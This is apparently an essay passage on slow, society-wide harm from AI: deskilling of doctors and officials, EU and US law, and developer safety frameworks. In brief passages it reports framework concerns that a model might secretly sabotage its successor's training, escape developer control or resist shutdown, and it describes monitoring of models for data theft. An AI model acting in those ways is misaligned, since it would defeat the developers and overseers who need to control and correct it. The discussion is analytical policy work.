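The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients while they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The Norwegian study also doesn't rule out a small lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before (95% confidence interval). The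 Polish study estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower, after adjusting for other factors. Some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

Neither study comes close to showing harm to a society, since 32 doctors in two countries can get worse at a task without endangering a health system. Neither tested the more worrying possibility that doctors who work with AI from their first day never acquire the skill. Even the least experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began and then did more without AI, so they had earlier experience to rely on. Once the only doctors left are ones who never learned the skill, a hospital can't restore it by switching the software off.

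Colonoscopy shows that a country could monitor a slow loss of skill fairly cheaply. Norway already has a national registry that records what each doctor finds. If the registry also recorded whether the doctor had used AI, and if every doctor did some examinations without it, officials could track how well doctors perform without AI for decades. Few other professions keep records like this.

### What national indicators can show

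For courts and elections, international indices are the nearest equivalent to a medical registry. The World Justice Project surveys the public and legal experts to score the rule of law in over 140 countries on a scale from 0 to 1. Varieties of Democracy, a research project based in Sweden, combines the judgements of thousands of experts, and some of its ratings go back to 1789. Unlike incident databases, these indices measure shared institutions directly and over long periods.

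National scores are much less helpful for finding out whether AI was responsible. A score can fall because of a war, a recession or a new president, and countries that adopt AI quickly differ from others in many ways. Researchers could compare regions or agencies that introduced the same system at different times, but national scores are too broad for this. An index of performance can also miss a loss of ability. If software makes a court faster and more consistent, the country's score may rise while its judges forget how to decide a hard case without help. A long-term record of harm therefore also needs narrower indicators for the particular ability at stake.

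### An invented case: benefits officials who rely on AI

Suppose a country has 10,000 officials who decide welfare claims, all of whom can decide a difficult claim correctly on their own. The ministry gives them an AI adviser that is usually right, so officials practise less, and new recruits learn to use the adviser instead of the rules. The number who can decide unaided falls by 5% a year. They make up 77% of the staff after five years, 60% after ten, and about 21% after 30 (0.95<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.21).

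Suppose too that the service needs 2,500 such officials to hear appeals, check the adviser's work and keep payments going if it fails. It has enough for 27 years but falls short in the 28th. In year 30, a faulty update stops payments to 40,000 families. Too few officials can work through the claims by hand, so the families wait a month and go without an average of $1,500 each, or $60 million in total.

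The incident scale of the MIT AI Risk Repository applies to single events, so this country would have no entry for the first 29 years and then one for the failed update. By the thresholds in Saeri and colleagues' rubric, which draws on the same earlier work, a loss of $60 million is level 3, or "substantial". If the ministry had kept enough skilled officials to restore payments in three days, the families would have missed about $6 million, a tenth as much, but the failure would still have been level 3.

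A long-range record would describe the decline itself. It might look like this in year 30:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Interest damaged | The state's ability to make lawful decisions on benefits, and to notice when its software does not |
| Reach | One country; everyone who claims benefits or may need to; about one generation so far |
| Delay | Decline from year 1; too few skilled officials from year 28; first serious failure in year 30 |
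| Time to reverse | About six years |
| Cause | Less practice, training based on the adviser, and retirement of experienced staff; nobody intended it |
| Indicator | Share of a random sample of officials who decide a set of test claims correctly without AI |
| Who can act | The ministry, by changing training; the national auditor, by running the tests; parliament, by setting a minimum number of skilled staff |

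How long the loss takes to reverse depends on how many people are left who can teach. If each skilled official can train two colleagues over three years, the 2,146 who remain in year 30 become 6,438 after three years and can train everyone else in the next three. In year 10, when 5,987 were left, one three-year round would have been enough. If the ministry waited until nobody had the skill, it would have to rebuild that skill from old manuals or borrow teachers from another country.

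The indicator would not need to be expensive. Testing 200 officials a year would give a result accurate to within about six percentage points. That is not precise enough to reliably detect the yearly drops of about four or five points in the early years, but it would clearly show the 23-point drop over the first five years. The auditor could therefore give a warning more than 20 years before the service ran short.

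In year 5, though, the record could show only a measured fall to 77%. The 21% figure for year 30 would be a forecast, assuming the decline continued at the same rate. If the decline slowed to 2% a year after year 5, 47% of officials would still have the skill in year 30 and the service would never have fallen short. The record should therefore keep measurements and forecasts in separate columns, so that nobody mistakes a forecast for damage that has already happened.

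The ministry might object that this isn't harm, because the adviser makes fewer mistakes than the officials used to. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation, and so have lost a skill without becoming less able to get where they want to go. The objection would succeed if the officials had only forgotten how to add up a claimant's income by hand. It is weaker here because the officials also checked the adviser, and a claimant who appeals needs somebody who can tell whether it has misread the law. If the ministry set up a separate team that could do this, and tested that team every year, the same fall to 21% might not belong in a record of harm.

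## Whether laws should act on long-range harm

Organisations seldom look for slow damage they cause unless a law requires it, though they are free to do so. A ministry could, for example, test its officials every year. Most current AI laws require organisations to look for more sudden harm, such as an attack, an accident or a death. The EU's AI Act has the broadest wording, which mentions harm to "the society as a whole".

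### What the EU means by systemic risk

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, quote the Act's definition of systemic risk, Article 3(65). It sets three conditions:

- The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they harm people's health or safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm can be actual or "reasonably foreseeable".
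- It can spread at scale along the value chain, for example from a model's developer to the hospitals that buy products based on the model.

The definition doesn't require a date, a victim or a minimum number of deaths, so slow damage to a country's elections could qualify before it happened. The condition about capabilities is much more restrictive. It excludes harm from small, single-purpose programs. Even if benefits officials lost their skill by relying on one of the most advanced models, someone would have to show that the risk was specific to advanced capabilities, which could be difficult because an older model might have made them just as dependent.

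People who worked on the rules disagree about how strictly to read this condition. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) cites a letter in which the Act's lead negotiators say that a systemic risk can result simply from large numbers of people adopting a model. Caroli helped to write the Act as a European Parliament staffer. The mention of "reach" supports the broader reading, but "specific to" is hard to reconcile with it. Samwald and colleagues read the condition more strictly. They treat a link to high-impact capabilities as essential, and the fact that a risk grows with a model's reach as only a contributing factor.

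### What changed between drafts of the Code

The Code of Practice sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies can show compliance in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but the duty is binding, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

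Independent experts wrote four versions of the Code, and the list of risks that every signatory must assess became shorter. In the table, "for consideration" means that a company must consider the risk but can conclude that its model does not pose it.

| Risk | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Required | Required | Required | Required |
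| Automated AI research | Required | Part of loss of human oversight | No separate category | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Required | Required | Optional | For consideration |
| Other harm to democratic processes | Optional | For consideration | Optional | For consideration |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) made the most allowance for slow harm. It described risks that could emerge gradually and unnoticed, with no clear actor behind them. Its category for manipulation included loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", though both can happen without a manipulator.

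The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) dropped both examples and explained how the experts had chosen their risks. They looked for harm that was fast, hard to reverse, likely to set off further harm, and that a few people or events could cause. The loss of a skill through thousands of separate purchases could be very hard to reverse, but it would be slow and have many causes. The experts also preferred risks that major international frameworks already recognised and that a model's developer could assess. Wanting some agreement that a risk exists is reasonable, but favouring recognised risks makes it difficult for a neglected harm to get onto the list, because neglect keeps it out of the other frameworks.

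Under the final Code, a risk can count as systemic in two ways. The first starts from the five broad types of risk in Appendix 1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A company uses these to list possible risks from its model, taking into account examples such as damage to democratic processes, economic security and public mental health, and then decides which of the listed risks are systemic. The second way applies to the four "specified" risks in the top row of the table, which count as systemic for every model that the rules cover.

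The two routes put very different demands on a company. It has to develop scenarios for how its model might help someone make a chemical weapon, analyse them and decide whether the risk is acceptable. It also has to consider the concentration of power, which the final Code names as an example and the first two drafts did not. But if it concludes that its model creates no such systemic risk, it doesn't have to analyse it further. Both early drafts named human agency among the wider risks, but the final examples leave it out. A company could still include it under risks to society as a whole, but would have to think of it unprompted.

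The experts defended the short compulsory list by arguing that other laws deal better with the optional risks, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). That is plausible for discrimination and privacy, on which the EU has long had laws, but less so for a population gradually losing the ability to check its software's output, because no other law is specifically about that. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report another motive. At a workshop on the third draft, a participant spoke of reducing the demands on companies so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation.

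Making a risk optional also affects what others can find out about it. In a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), civil society groups warned that developers could refuse to tell the companies that use their models about any optional risk they had not selected. However, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) stated that a gap in the Code does not release a developer from its duty to assess systemic risks. The Commission could therefore still ask a company about a harm that the Code leaves out, though this would be harder to justify.

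Some critics wanted the compulsory list to be longer, but Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), commenting on the first draft, objected that it gave too much weight to remote and speculative dangers, the ones that some large developers had already chosen to work on. Hugging Face expected most systemic harm to come from companies using immature AI at enormous scale without bad intentions, for example when faulty AI-written code causes a global computer outage. It also thought that manipulation depends too much on context to be assessed by testing a model alone. The same is true of most civilisational harm. A developer can test whether its model explains how to grow a virus, but testing the model will not show whether a benefits service in Portugal is losing its skilled staff.

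### Why slow harm seldom has to be reported

Companies that sign the Code also promise to report serious incidents. They have to send a first report within a fixed time of learning that their model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

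The report must give the incident's start and end dates, the victim or affected group, and the chain of events that led to it. Approximate dates are acceptable, so an incident could last for months, but somebody must be able to identify when it began. None of the deadlines covers damage to democracy, shared knowledge or society as a whole, although all of these could be systemic risks under the Act. A company might correctly predict that its model would erode trust in elections, watch it happen, and have no deadline for reporting it unless the damage also broke a rule on fundamental rights.

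The Code's other timeframes are also short. Signatories review their safety frameworks at least once a year, with the next 12 months in mind, and keep incident records for at least five years. In the invented benefits service, by contrast, the shortage of skilled officials took 28 years to appear.

American state laws more explicitly require a single event. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". The term covers harm that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that does over $1 billion of damage to property, but only if it arises from "a single incident". The AI model must also have done one of a few specified things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in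 2026, closely follows this definition, and Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, the same year.

Suppose a medical chatbot gives fatally wrong advice to 60 people in separate conversations. California's law would not count these deaths, even though they exceed its threshold, because they do not come from one incident and bad advice is not one of the model behaviours the law covers. The law would not count the collapse of a country's courts either, because a working court is neither a person nor property.

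An advantage of these thresholds is that a company can tell in advance what they cover. They were also meant to prevent disasters, so it would be unfair to criticise them for not doing something else. What they omit matters only if no other law covers it.

### Evidence that other laws leave a gap

The broadest evidence comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which used a language model to check about 1,000 documents for coverage of its 24 kinds of risk. The documents came from AGORA, a collection of AI laws, bills and policies maintained by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory. The five most covered risks were security vulnerabilities, governance failure, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The five least covered were AI welfare, risks from several AI systems interacting, economic and cultural devaluation, power centralisation and environmental harm.

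Two of the five neglected risks are central to civilisational harm: power centralisation, and economic and cultural devaluation. The Repository suggests that lawmakers may write more about risks that fit existing legal concepts. A legislator who wants a clause on data security can copy one from an earlier law, but will find little to copy on the decline of a profession.

The Repository warns against reading too much into the ranking. Most of the documents are American government proposals written in English. The majority are federal, and many never became law. The language model also tended to find coverage where there was none in documents that used governance vocabulary. This tendency to overcount may have helped put "governance failure" near the top, but it also makes the low scores more convincing.

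Older laws on some of these subjects are a bigger problem for the conclusion. Competition law, limits on campaign spending and the separation of powers all restrain the concentration of power without mentioning AI, so a collection of AI documents would miss them. Power centralisation may therefore be less neglected than it looks. It is harder to argue that existing law covers cultural devaluation, although some countries protect minority languages or subsidise traditional crafts.

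Kommerskollegium's *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade, looks for the gap in the content of EU law instead of counting documents. It is about harm that builds up from products and services that are individually lawful. A shopping app that learns to show a customer urgent discounts is probably doing nothing illegal. If every app does this to millions of people for years, buying on impulse and on credit may become normal. Kommerskollegium divides such risks into three kinds:

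- Informational risks concern what people can find out, such as when ranking software promotes misleading reviews across a whole market.
- Cognitive risks concern how people interpret information over the long term. Two professions might come to rely on AI summaries from such different sources that they no longer agree on what counts as evidence.
- Behavioural risks concern what people do, such as when an app's design makes them dependent on it or steers their choices.

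According to Kommerskollegium, none of the main EU laws fully covers these risks. The AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort behaviour and cause harm, but not gradual influence by ordinary means. Product safety law covers mental health, but in practice only when the damage is concrete, immediate and traceable to the product. The Digital Services Act comes closest, because it makes platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU assess systemic risks, including those to public debate and elections. But Kommerskollegium objects that the Act sets no level of damage at which a regulator must act if the content is legal.

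The gap is also institutional. Some authorities inspect products and others supervise platforms, but none has a clear mandate to address long-term effects on society. A regulator who noticed that people were losing the ability to judge evidence would have nobody to refer the problem to.

Kommerskollegium is less persuasive on how large these effects are. It cites a 2010 experiment on 61 million Facebook users, in which a message encouraging people to vote led to roughly 340,000 extra votes. This is good evidence that a tiny influence on each person can add up to a large total. But the message was a simple banner, the experiment lasted one day, and higher turnout is not usually considered harmful. Kommerskollegium acknowledges that researchers still dispute the size of filter bubbles, in which people see mostly what they already agree with, and that there is little evidence on trade, its main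 interest. It calls for regulators to recognise these risks and use existing laws more fully, and does not propose a new law.

### Remedies from environmental law

Lawmakers have dealt with a similar problem in pollution. One factory's smoke may do little measurable harm to any one neighbour, but a hundred factories can ruin a region's air for people not yet born. In an article distinguishing societal from individual harm, Smuha borrows three remedies from the EU's response to pollution.

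The first is an impact assessment. Before using AI in its decisions, a public body would have to describe the likely effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, publish the result and invite comments. In the invented benefits service, a retired official or a claimants' charity could have asked then who would hear appeals in 20 years. The ministry would have had to answer, though it might still have bought the adviser.

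Public monitoring would continue after the decision. The European Environment Agency collects independent information on air, water and wildlife, and Smuha suggests a new or existing body could do the same for the effects of AI on shared interests. She accepts that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, and proposes breaking it into parts that people can check. The yearly test of officials described in the previous section covers one such part.

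Smuha also proposes rights that do not depend on personal injury. Under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental decisions, people can request environmental information from public bodies without giving a reason, comment on plans, and challenge decisions that violate these rights. An equivalent for AI would let a citizen sue a ministry for skipping its impact assessment, even if the software had never handled her case. Voters whose individual losses are too small to support a lawsuit could then still go to court.

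Smuha criticised the proposed AI Act for giving the public no part in enforcing it. The adopted Act partly addresses her criticism. It will require many public bodies to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before using them, and it allows anyone with grounds to suspect a breach to complain to the authorities. But complaints must be about a breach of the Act, so they would not help against slow damage from a system that complied with it.

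Her comparison with pollution has limits, several of which she points out herself. Different interests may need different remedies. Some of the harm is also not specific to AI, so a law about AI could be the wrong tool. For example, if the concern is that officials will forget how to decide claims, a rule on minimum skills would work just as well against conventional software or a contractor who does all the work. It is also unclear how far the EU has the legal power to protect a shared interest such as the rule of law. The history of environmental policy is encouraging on this point, because the EU passed its first environmental laws using its powers over trade and got an explicit power to protect the environment only later.

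### Is "society as a whole" too vague for a law?

A company should be able to find out what the law prohibits before it can be fined. "Damage to society as a whole" could describe the effects of almost any popular invention. Television changed how families spent their evenings, and a regulator in 1955 could have classed that change as harm. Such a vague category gives cautious companies a reason to drop harmless products and lets other companies dispute whether the law applies to them.

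Smuha's supporters can answer that a duty to investigate does not need as precise a definition as a prohibition. A motorway builder has to study the effects on wildlife, without anyone first having to settle exactly how many animal deaths would be too many. Critics can reply that a motorway builder has a route and a traffic forecast, while the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know whether customers will use it to write poems or decide asylum claims. Hugging Face adds that if the science is weak, only large companies can afford to produce impressive paperwork.

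I think the reply succeeds against asking model developers to predict the future of society.

This objection is much weaker against asking a ministry to assess a particular system, because the ministry knows who will use it, for what, and which skills its staff will stop practising. Such an assessment would also cover the small, single-purpose programs that fall outside the EU's definition of systemic risk.

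### How much proof should a law require?

Kommerskollegium concedes that harm to thinking and behaviour is difficult to define, prove and attribute. Suppose turnout in a country falls from 75% to 60% over 15 years, while most people start getting their news from chatbots. Duller elections, a discredited party or a change in registration rules might explain the fall equally well. Even if researchers could show that chatbots had contributed, a court would still have to divide the blame among a dozen developers and the voters who chose to use their chatbots.

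People who want to act anyway appeal to the precautionary principle, which permits action against a serious danger before the science is complete. Samwald and colleagues include it in the Code and add that companies should consider current adoption trends when they identify risks. Kommerskollegium points to EU chemicals law, which at first dealt with particular substances and isolated hazards. The EU only later adopted REACH, a system that considers the combined effect of many chemicals across all their uses. Kommerskollegium also warns that a regulator who waits for identifiable victims may act too late to reverse the damage, and thinks this is roughly what happened with social media.

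Opponents can say that caution also harms people. If the benefits adviser makes fewer mistakes than the officials did, every year of delay leaves some families without money they are owed. In its comments on the third draft, also titled *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face preferred updating the Code regularly so that companies could deal with more immediate concerns instead of guessing what the technology would look like years ahead.

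Regular updates are a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but they work only if somebody collects the information needed to justify them. This suggests requiring more proof for more intrusive measures. A plausible mechanism and an inexpensive test are enough to justify monitoring, but a ban or a claim for damages should need good evidence that the system caused the harm. The reversed burden of proof in the Maastricht Principles is easier to defend when a loss would be permanent than when six years of retraining would repair it.

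### Who would decide what counts as harm?

A government with the power to prevent damage to shared knowledge also has a say in what people ought to believe. Kommerskollegium's examples show how easily this can happen. It gives a hypothetical case of cognitive risk in which news feeds underreport the successes of European technology firms. Elsewhere it worries about software that spreads the view that EU regulation suppresses innovation. That view may be wrong, but it is an ordinary political opinion, and EU regulators have the most reason to dislike it.

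Kommerskollegium also compares the EU with China, which openly treats the influence of algorithms as a social and security risk and can intervene on a large scale. This approach comes with state control of information and a lack of legal protection for individuals. In the United States, free-speech law blocks most attempts to regulate lawful content, so people challenge harmful products mainly by suing over deceptive or addictive design, especially when children use the products. These lawsuits come late and take a long time, but they do not require an official to decide which opinions are healthy.

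Supporters of wider categories can avoid much of this danger by protecting abilities and leaving opinions alone. A monitor could check whether voters can find out who paid for an advertisement, or whether judges can decide a case without software, and neither result depends on which party is in power. Kommerskollegium similarly advises regulators to concentrate on identifiable mechanisms, such as designs that maximise the time people spend on an app. The right to sue without a personal injury would also help, because citizens could use it against the government's own systems.

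These safeguards would not stop a determined government, which could appoint loyal monitors and stop publishing awkward results. Such a government probably wouldn't need an AI law to control the press, but it might find one containing the words "harm to society" useful. Smuha notes that even EU members, which have all committed to the same values, interpret them differently. That is a good reason to name the particular abilities in the law and to use general phrases such as "society as a whole" only in the duty to investigate.

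### What would it cost?

Assessing the long-range effects of every AI product would be expensive, and large companies could bear the cost more easily than smaller competitors. To limit this disadvantage, existing laws exempt small firms or simplify their obligations, as the Code does, or apply only above a certain size, as the most demanding rules of the Digital Services Act do. A size threshold works well when a few very large companies cause the harm, but it fails when thousands of small suppliers each contribute a little, since all of them fall below it.

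Monitoring the institution that might be damaged avoids this difficulty, because the number of suppliers does not matter. It can also take little staff time. If each of the 200 yearly tests in the invented benefits service took an official half a day, the service would lose 100 of the about 2.2 million days its 10,000 officials work each year. That is roughly one day in 22,000, plus the time needed to write and mark the tests.

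Opponents can fairly object that this is what it takes to monitor just one ability in one service. A country has thousands of abilities it might lose, and testing them all would be a burden. A government would have to choose, and could sensibly begin where a failure would affect many people, replacements would take years to train, and only the people whose skill is declining can notice the decline.

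## How AI developers use such categories

AI developers, like governments, have to choose which dangers to look for. The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which describe what abilities would lead the company to treat a model as dangerous and how it would then respond. Some laws now require these frameworks, but the companies largely choose the categories of danger. The frameworks almost entirely leave out slow harm to whole societies, which gets more attention in the documents that set out how a model should behave.

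### What the safety frameworks track

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A dash means the framework has no category for that danger.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
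| Nuclear and radiological weapons | – | Under research | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | – | Yes | Yes |
| AI that automates AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI acting against its developer's intentions | Yes | Under research | Yes |
| Persuasion or manipulation | – | Removed in 2025 | Yes |
| Gradual loss of skill, shared knowledge or self-government | – | – | – |

OpenAI's categories may soon change. In August 2026 the company said its framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still assesses the model in the same three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

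The frameworks do cover some delayed harm. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and one of its thresholds concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly more likely. For example, a model working inside an AI company might secretly change how the company trains its successor. Google DeepMind worries that AI able to automate AI research could reduce society's ability to manage every other risk from AI. In both cases the damage might take years to appear, but the company can look for the dangerous ability in a single model today.

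### Why sudden harm gets a threshold

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The gradual loss of skill among the invented benefits officials is plausible and could become irreversible, so its slowness would not rule it out. It would probably fail the other three criteria. Testing the model wouldn't measure it, because the loss happens in the officials. It isn't clearly novel, since older software could have the same effect. And OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, which leaves no obvious way to count a state that can no longer check its own decisions.

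These limits make practical sense because a threshold is useful when a company can test a model, find a dangerous ability and hold the model back until it has safeguards. Anthropic says it wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that its usage rules and societal impacts research deal with other concerns.

When a developer's framework leaves out a harm, the framework's procedures don't apply to it. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires the company to publish a report on catastrophic risk every three to six months and to explain in it why the benefits of its models justify the risks. The policy requires no such report on harms such as lost skills or weakened courts.

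OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in shows how much a company will spend to guard against a danger it can see. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new software that monitors the company's most capable models for unauthorised access, data theft and similar behaviour. The software is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes and adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. Monitoring harm that builds slowly might cost far less, but the company would have to continue for decades, and the harm would not trigger an alarm on any single day.

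### How persuasion left one framework and entered another

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion. A model would have reached the highest threshold if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 because persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. OpenAI said it would handle the risk in other ways, including its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse.

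In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI did not even list persuasion as an area for further research. He accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem, but doesn't think this excuses the company. He seems right about the extreme case. A ban on campaign work would do little to contain a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, because the danger would come from the ability, not from one use of it. OpenAI's decision follows from its definitions, but that is also a reason to question them.

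Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a "harmful manipulation" category in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold "exploratory" the following March. To study manipulation, its researchers first measure participants' opinions on a subject. They then randomly assign participants to a comparison group without AI, a model with explicit instructions to steer them, or a model without such explicit instructions. Afterwards they measure opinions again and observe what participants do.

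This is a sound way to test whether a conversation changes minds. But the category is narrower than the loss of shared knowledge, because Google DeepMind classifies it as misuse, which requires intent to cause harm. If a popular assistant moved a whole country towards the same opinions without anyone intending it, the threshold would probably not apply.

### What Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to weigh

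Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the values and judgement the company wants the model to have. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic plans to have AI search its development records for training data that conflicts with the constitution.

Much of Anthropic's constitution for Claude concerns familiar harms to users and other people, but it also says Claude should avoid damaging the structures through which a society debates, makes decisions and governs itself. One of its two main examples is the illegitimate concentration of power. AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help with a power grab, so the constitution says Claude should refuse as they might have done, even when the request comes from Anthropic. Claude should consider whether the process for gaining power is fair, whether courts, voters or the press could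 still hold those involved to account, and whether they are acting openly. Helping a candidate improve a speech would easily pass these tests. Helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society is one of the few things the constitution forbids outright. In lesser cases, Claude has to weigh the harm against the benefits of helping.

The other example is damage to what the constitution calls "epistemic autonomy", roughly people's ability to reason well and reach their own conclusions. Claude shouldn't manipulate people, and on contested political questions it should by default give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself. It is acceptable for people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula may not want to learn to write one, but a student who has asked to learn needs different help.

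This is closer to Smuha's idea of societal harm than any of the three frameworks. The constitution also has Claude consider how severe and reversible a harm is and how many people it would affect. But Claude weighs these factors within one conversation at a time. If it softens an answer to protect someone's independence of mind, nobody outside Anthropic can count how often it does so or check whether it helped.

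In 2025 Anthropic published a scheme for its own staff with five dimensions of harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. Assessors consider factors such as likelihood, scale and duration for each. The published version has no severity levels. It can remind an assessor to consider harm to the courts, for example, but it does not help her decide whether a small risk of that harm outweighs a large benefit to users.

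### One question in a million conversations

Suppose a country of ten million voters holds a referendum on letting the government appoint judges directly. A voter pastes the official leaflets from both sides into a chatbot and asks how she should vote.

Taken alone, this conversation hardly matters to anyone else. She wants an opinion, she can ignore it, and she has one vote. The most helpful answer may well be a frank recommendation, and if the model is slightly biased, the harm to the country is negligible.

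Suppose a million voters ask the same model and it recommends Yes to all of them. Half already lean towards Yes. Of the 500,000 leaning towards No, only 5% change their minds, which moves 25,000 votes. No would have won by 5,020,000 votes to 4,980,000, but Yes wins by 5,005,000 to 4,995,000, and the government gets to choose the judges.

Human advisers could be just as biased and do much less damage. If 1,000 of them each spoke to 1,000 of these voters, were equally persuasive, and were each as likely to favour one side as the other, most of their influence would cancel out. The net shift would usually be well under 2,000 votes. The influence of copies of one model doesn't cancel out in this way, and the constitution warns that their mistakes can compound because they all tend to make the same choices.

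The constitution therefore suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might send a particular message and ask which way of responding would be best for all of them. This method is mainly for requests that a few people might misuse, but it also works when nobody means harm. In the invented referendum, the developer might compare three policies.

| Policy | For this voter | For a million voters |
|---|---|---|
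| Recommend Yes | A quick, frank answer | 25,000 votes move and the result changes |
| Refuse to discuss it | No help with a difficult question | The model moves no votes, but people may vote with less understanding |
| Explain both sides and ask what matters to her | More work, and possibly an irritating answer | If 1% change their minds in the same direction, 5,000 votes move and No still wins |

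Explaining both sides looks best here, although it isn't neutral. A summary that left out a good argument would leave it out for a million people. This approach is also less frank with this voter than a friend would be, because of what might happen in other people's conversations. That seems justified when everyone's decisions combine into one result that is hard to undo, but it wouldn't be for advice on which sofa to buy.

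A model can't do this arithmetic by itself, because Claude has no data on how many other voters are asking, how many will change their minds, or what rival chatbots are telling them. The developer could estimate the number of voters from usage data, and an experiment like Google DeepMind's could measure how many people change their minds. A threshold for exceptionally persuasive models would not replace these estimates, since a model that sways one hesitant voter in twenty isn't exceptionally persuasive but changes the result because so many people use it.

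### Should companies grade harm they profit from?

A company might not welcome the results of measuring all this, because people who depend on a chatbot use it more, so a habit that reduces their independence can also bring in income. Sharma and colleagues found that users tend to like conversations that carry this risk. Yet the companies themselves mostly decide how serious such harm is. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the current version, finds improvements but says that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

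Competition makes this worse. When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, since its own model would then add little risk. That is reasonable for one release, but if ten companies each contribute a tenth of the damage to public debate, each can say that stopping alone would make little difference.

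Critics can also object that the companies are choosing a society's values for it. Claude's constitution, for example, was written by a group nobody elected, and people in Budapest, Lagos and Singapore may disagree with a company in San Francisco about whether a ruler is gathering power legitimately.

The developers' best reply is that a model can't avoid the question. When a voter asks how to vote, a recommendation, a refusal and a balanced summary all reflect somebody's judgement about what a chatbot should do. Publishing the rule at least lets people argue with that judgement. Anthropic agrees that it shouldn't be the final judge. Its policy says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. The company won't commit to carrying out all its recommendations alone,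 because if careful companies paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development. Its constitution also concedes that a wiser civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and with less commercial pressure.

OpenAI puts more trust in competition. Its November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for people to keep control of their own future and proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. It also argues that commercial competition gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. In the invented referendum, competition could help a great deal. If five equally popular models each had an even chance of favouring either side, the result would change only if all five favoured Yes, a one in 32 chance. But models trained on much the same text may well share the same bias, in which case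 having five is hardly better than having one.

Publishing rules answers the objection about secrecy better than the one about profit, because it doesn't give anyone else a veto. Anthropic's policy does provide for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but it requires them only when a report on a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic asks for a review. These reports are about catastrophic risk. Reviewers could also examine slower harm without having to settle what a good society looks like. They could ask each model the referendum question a few thousand times, in different words and posing as voters with different views, and publish how often its answers favoured each side.
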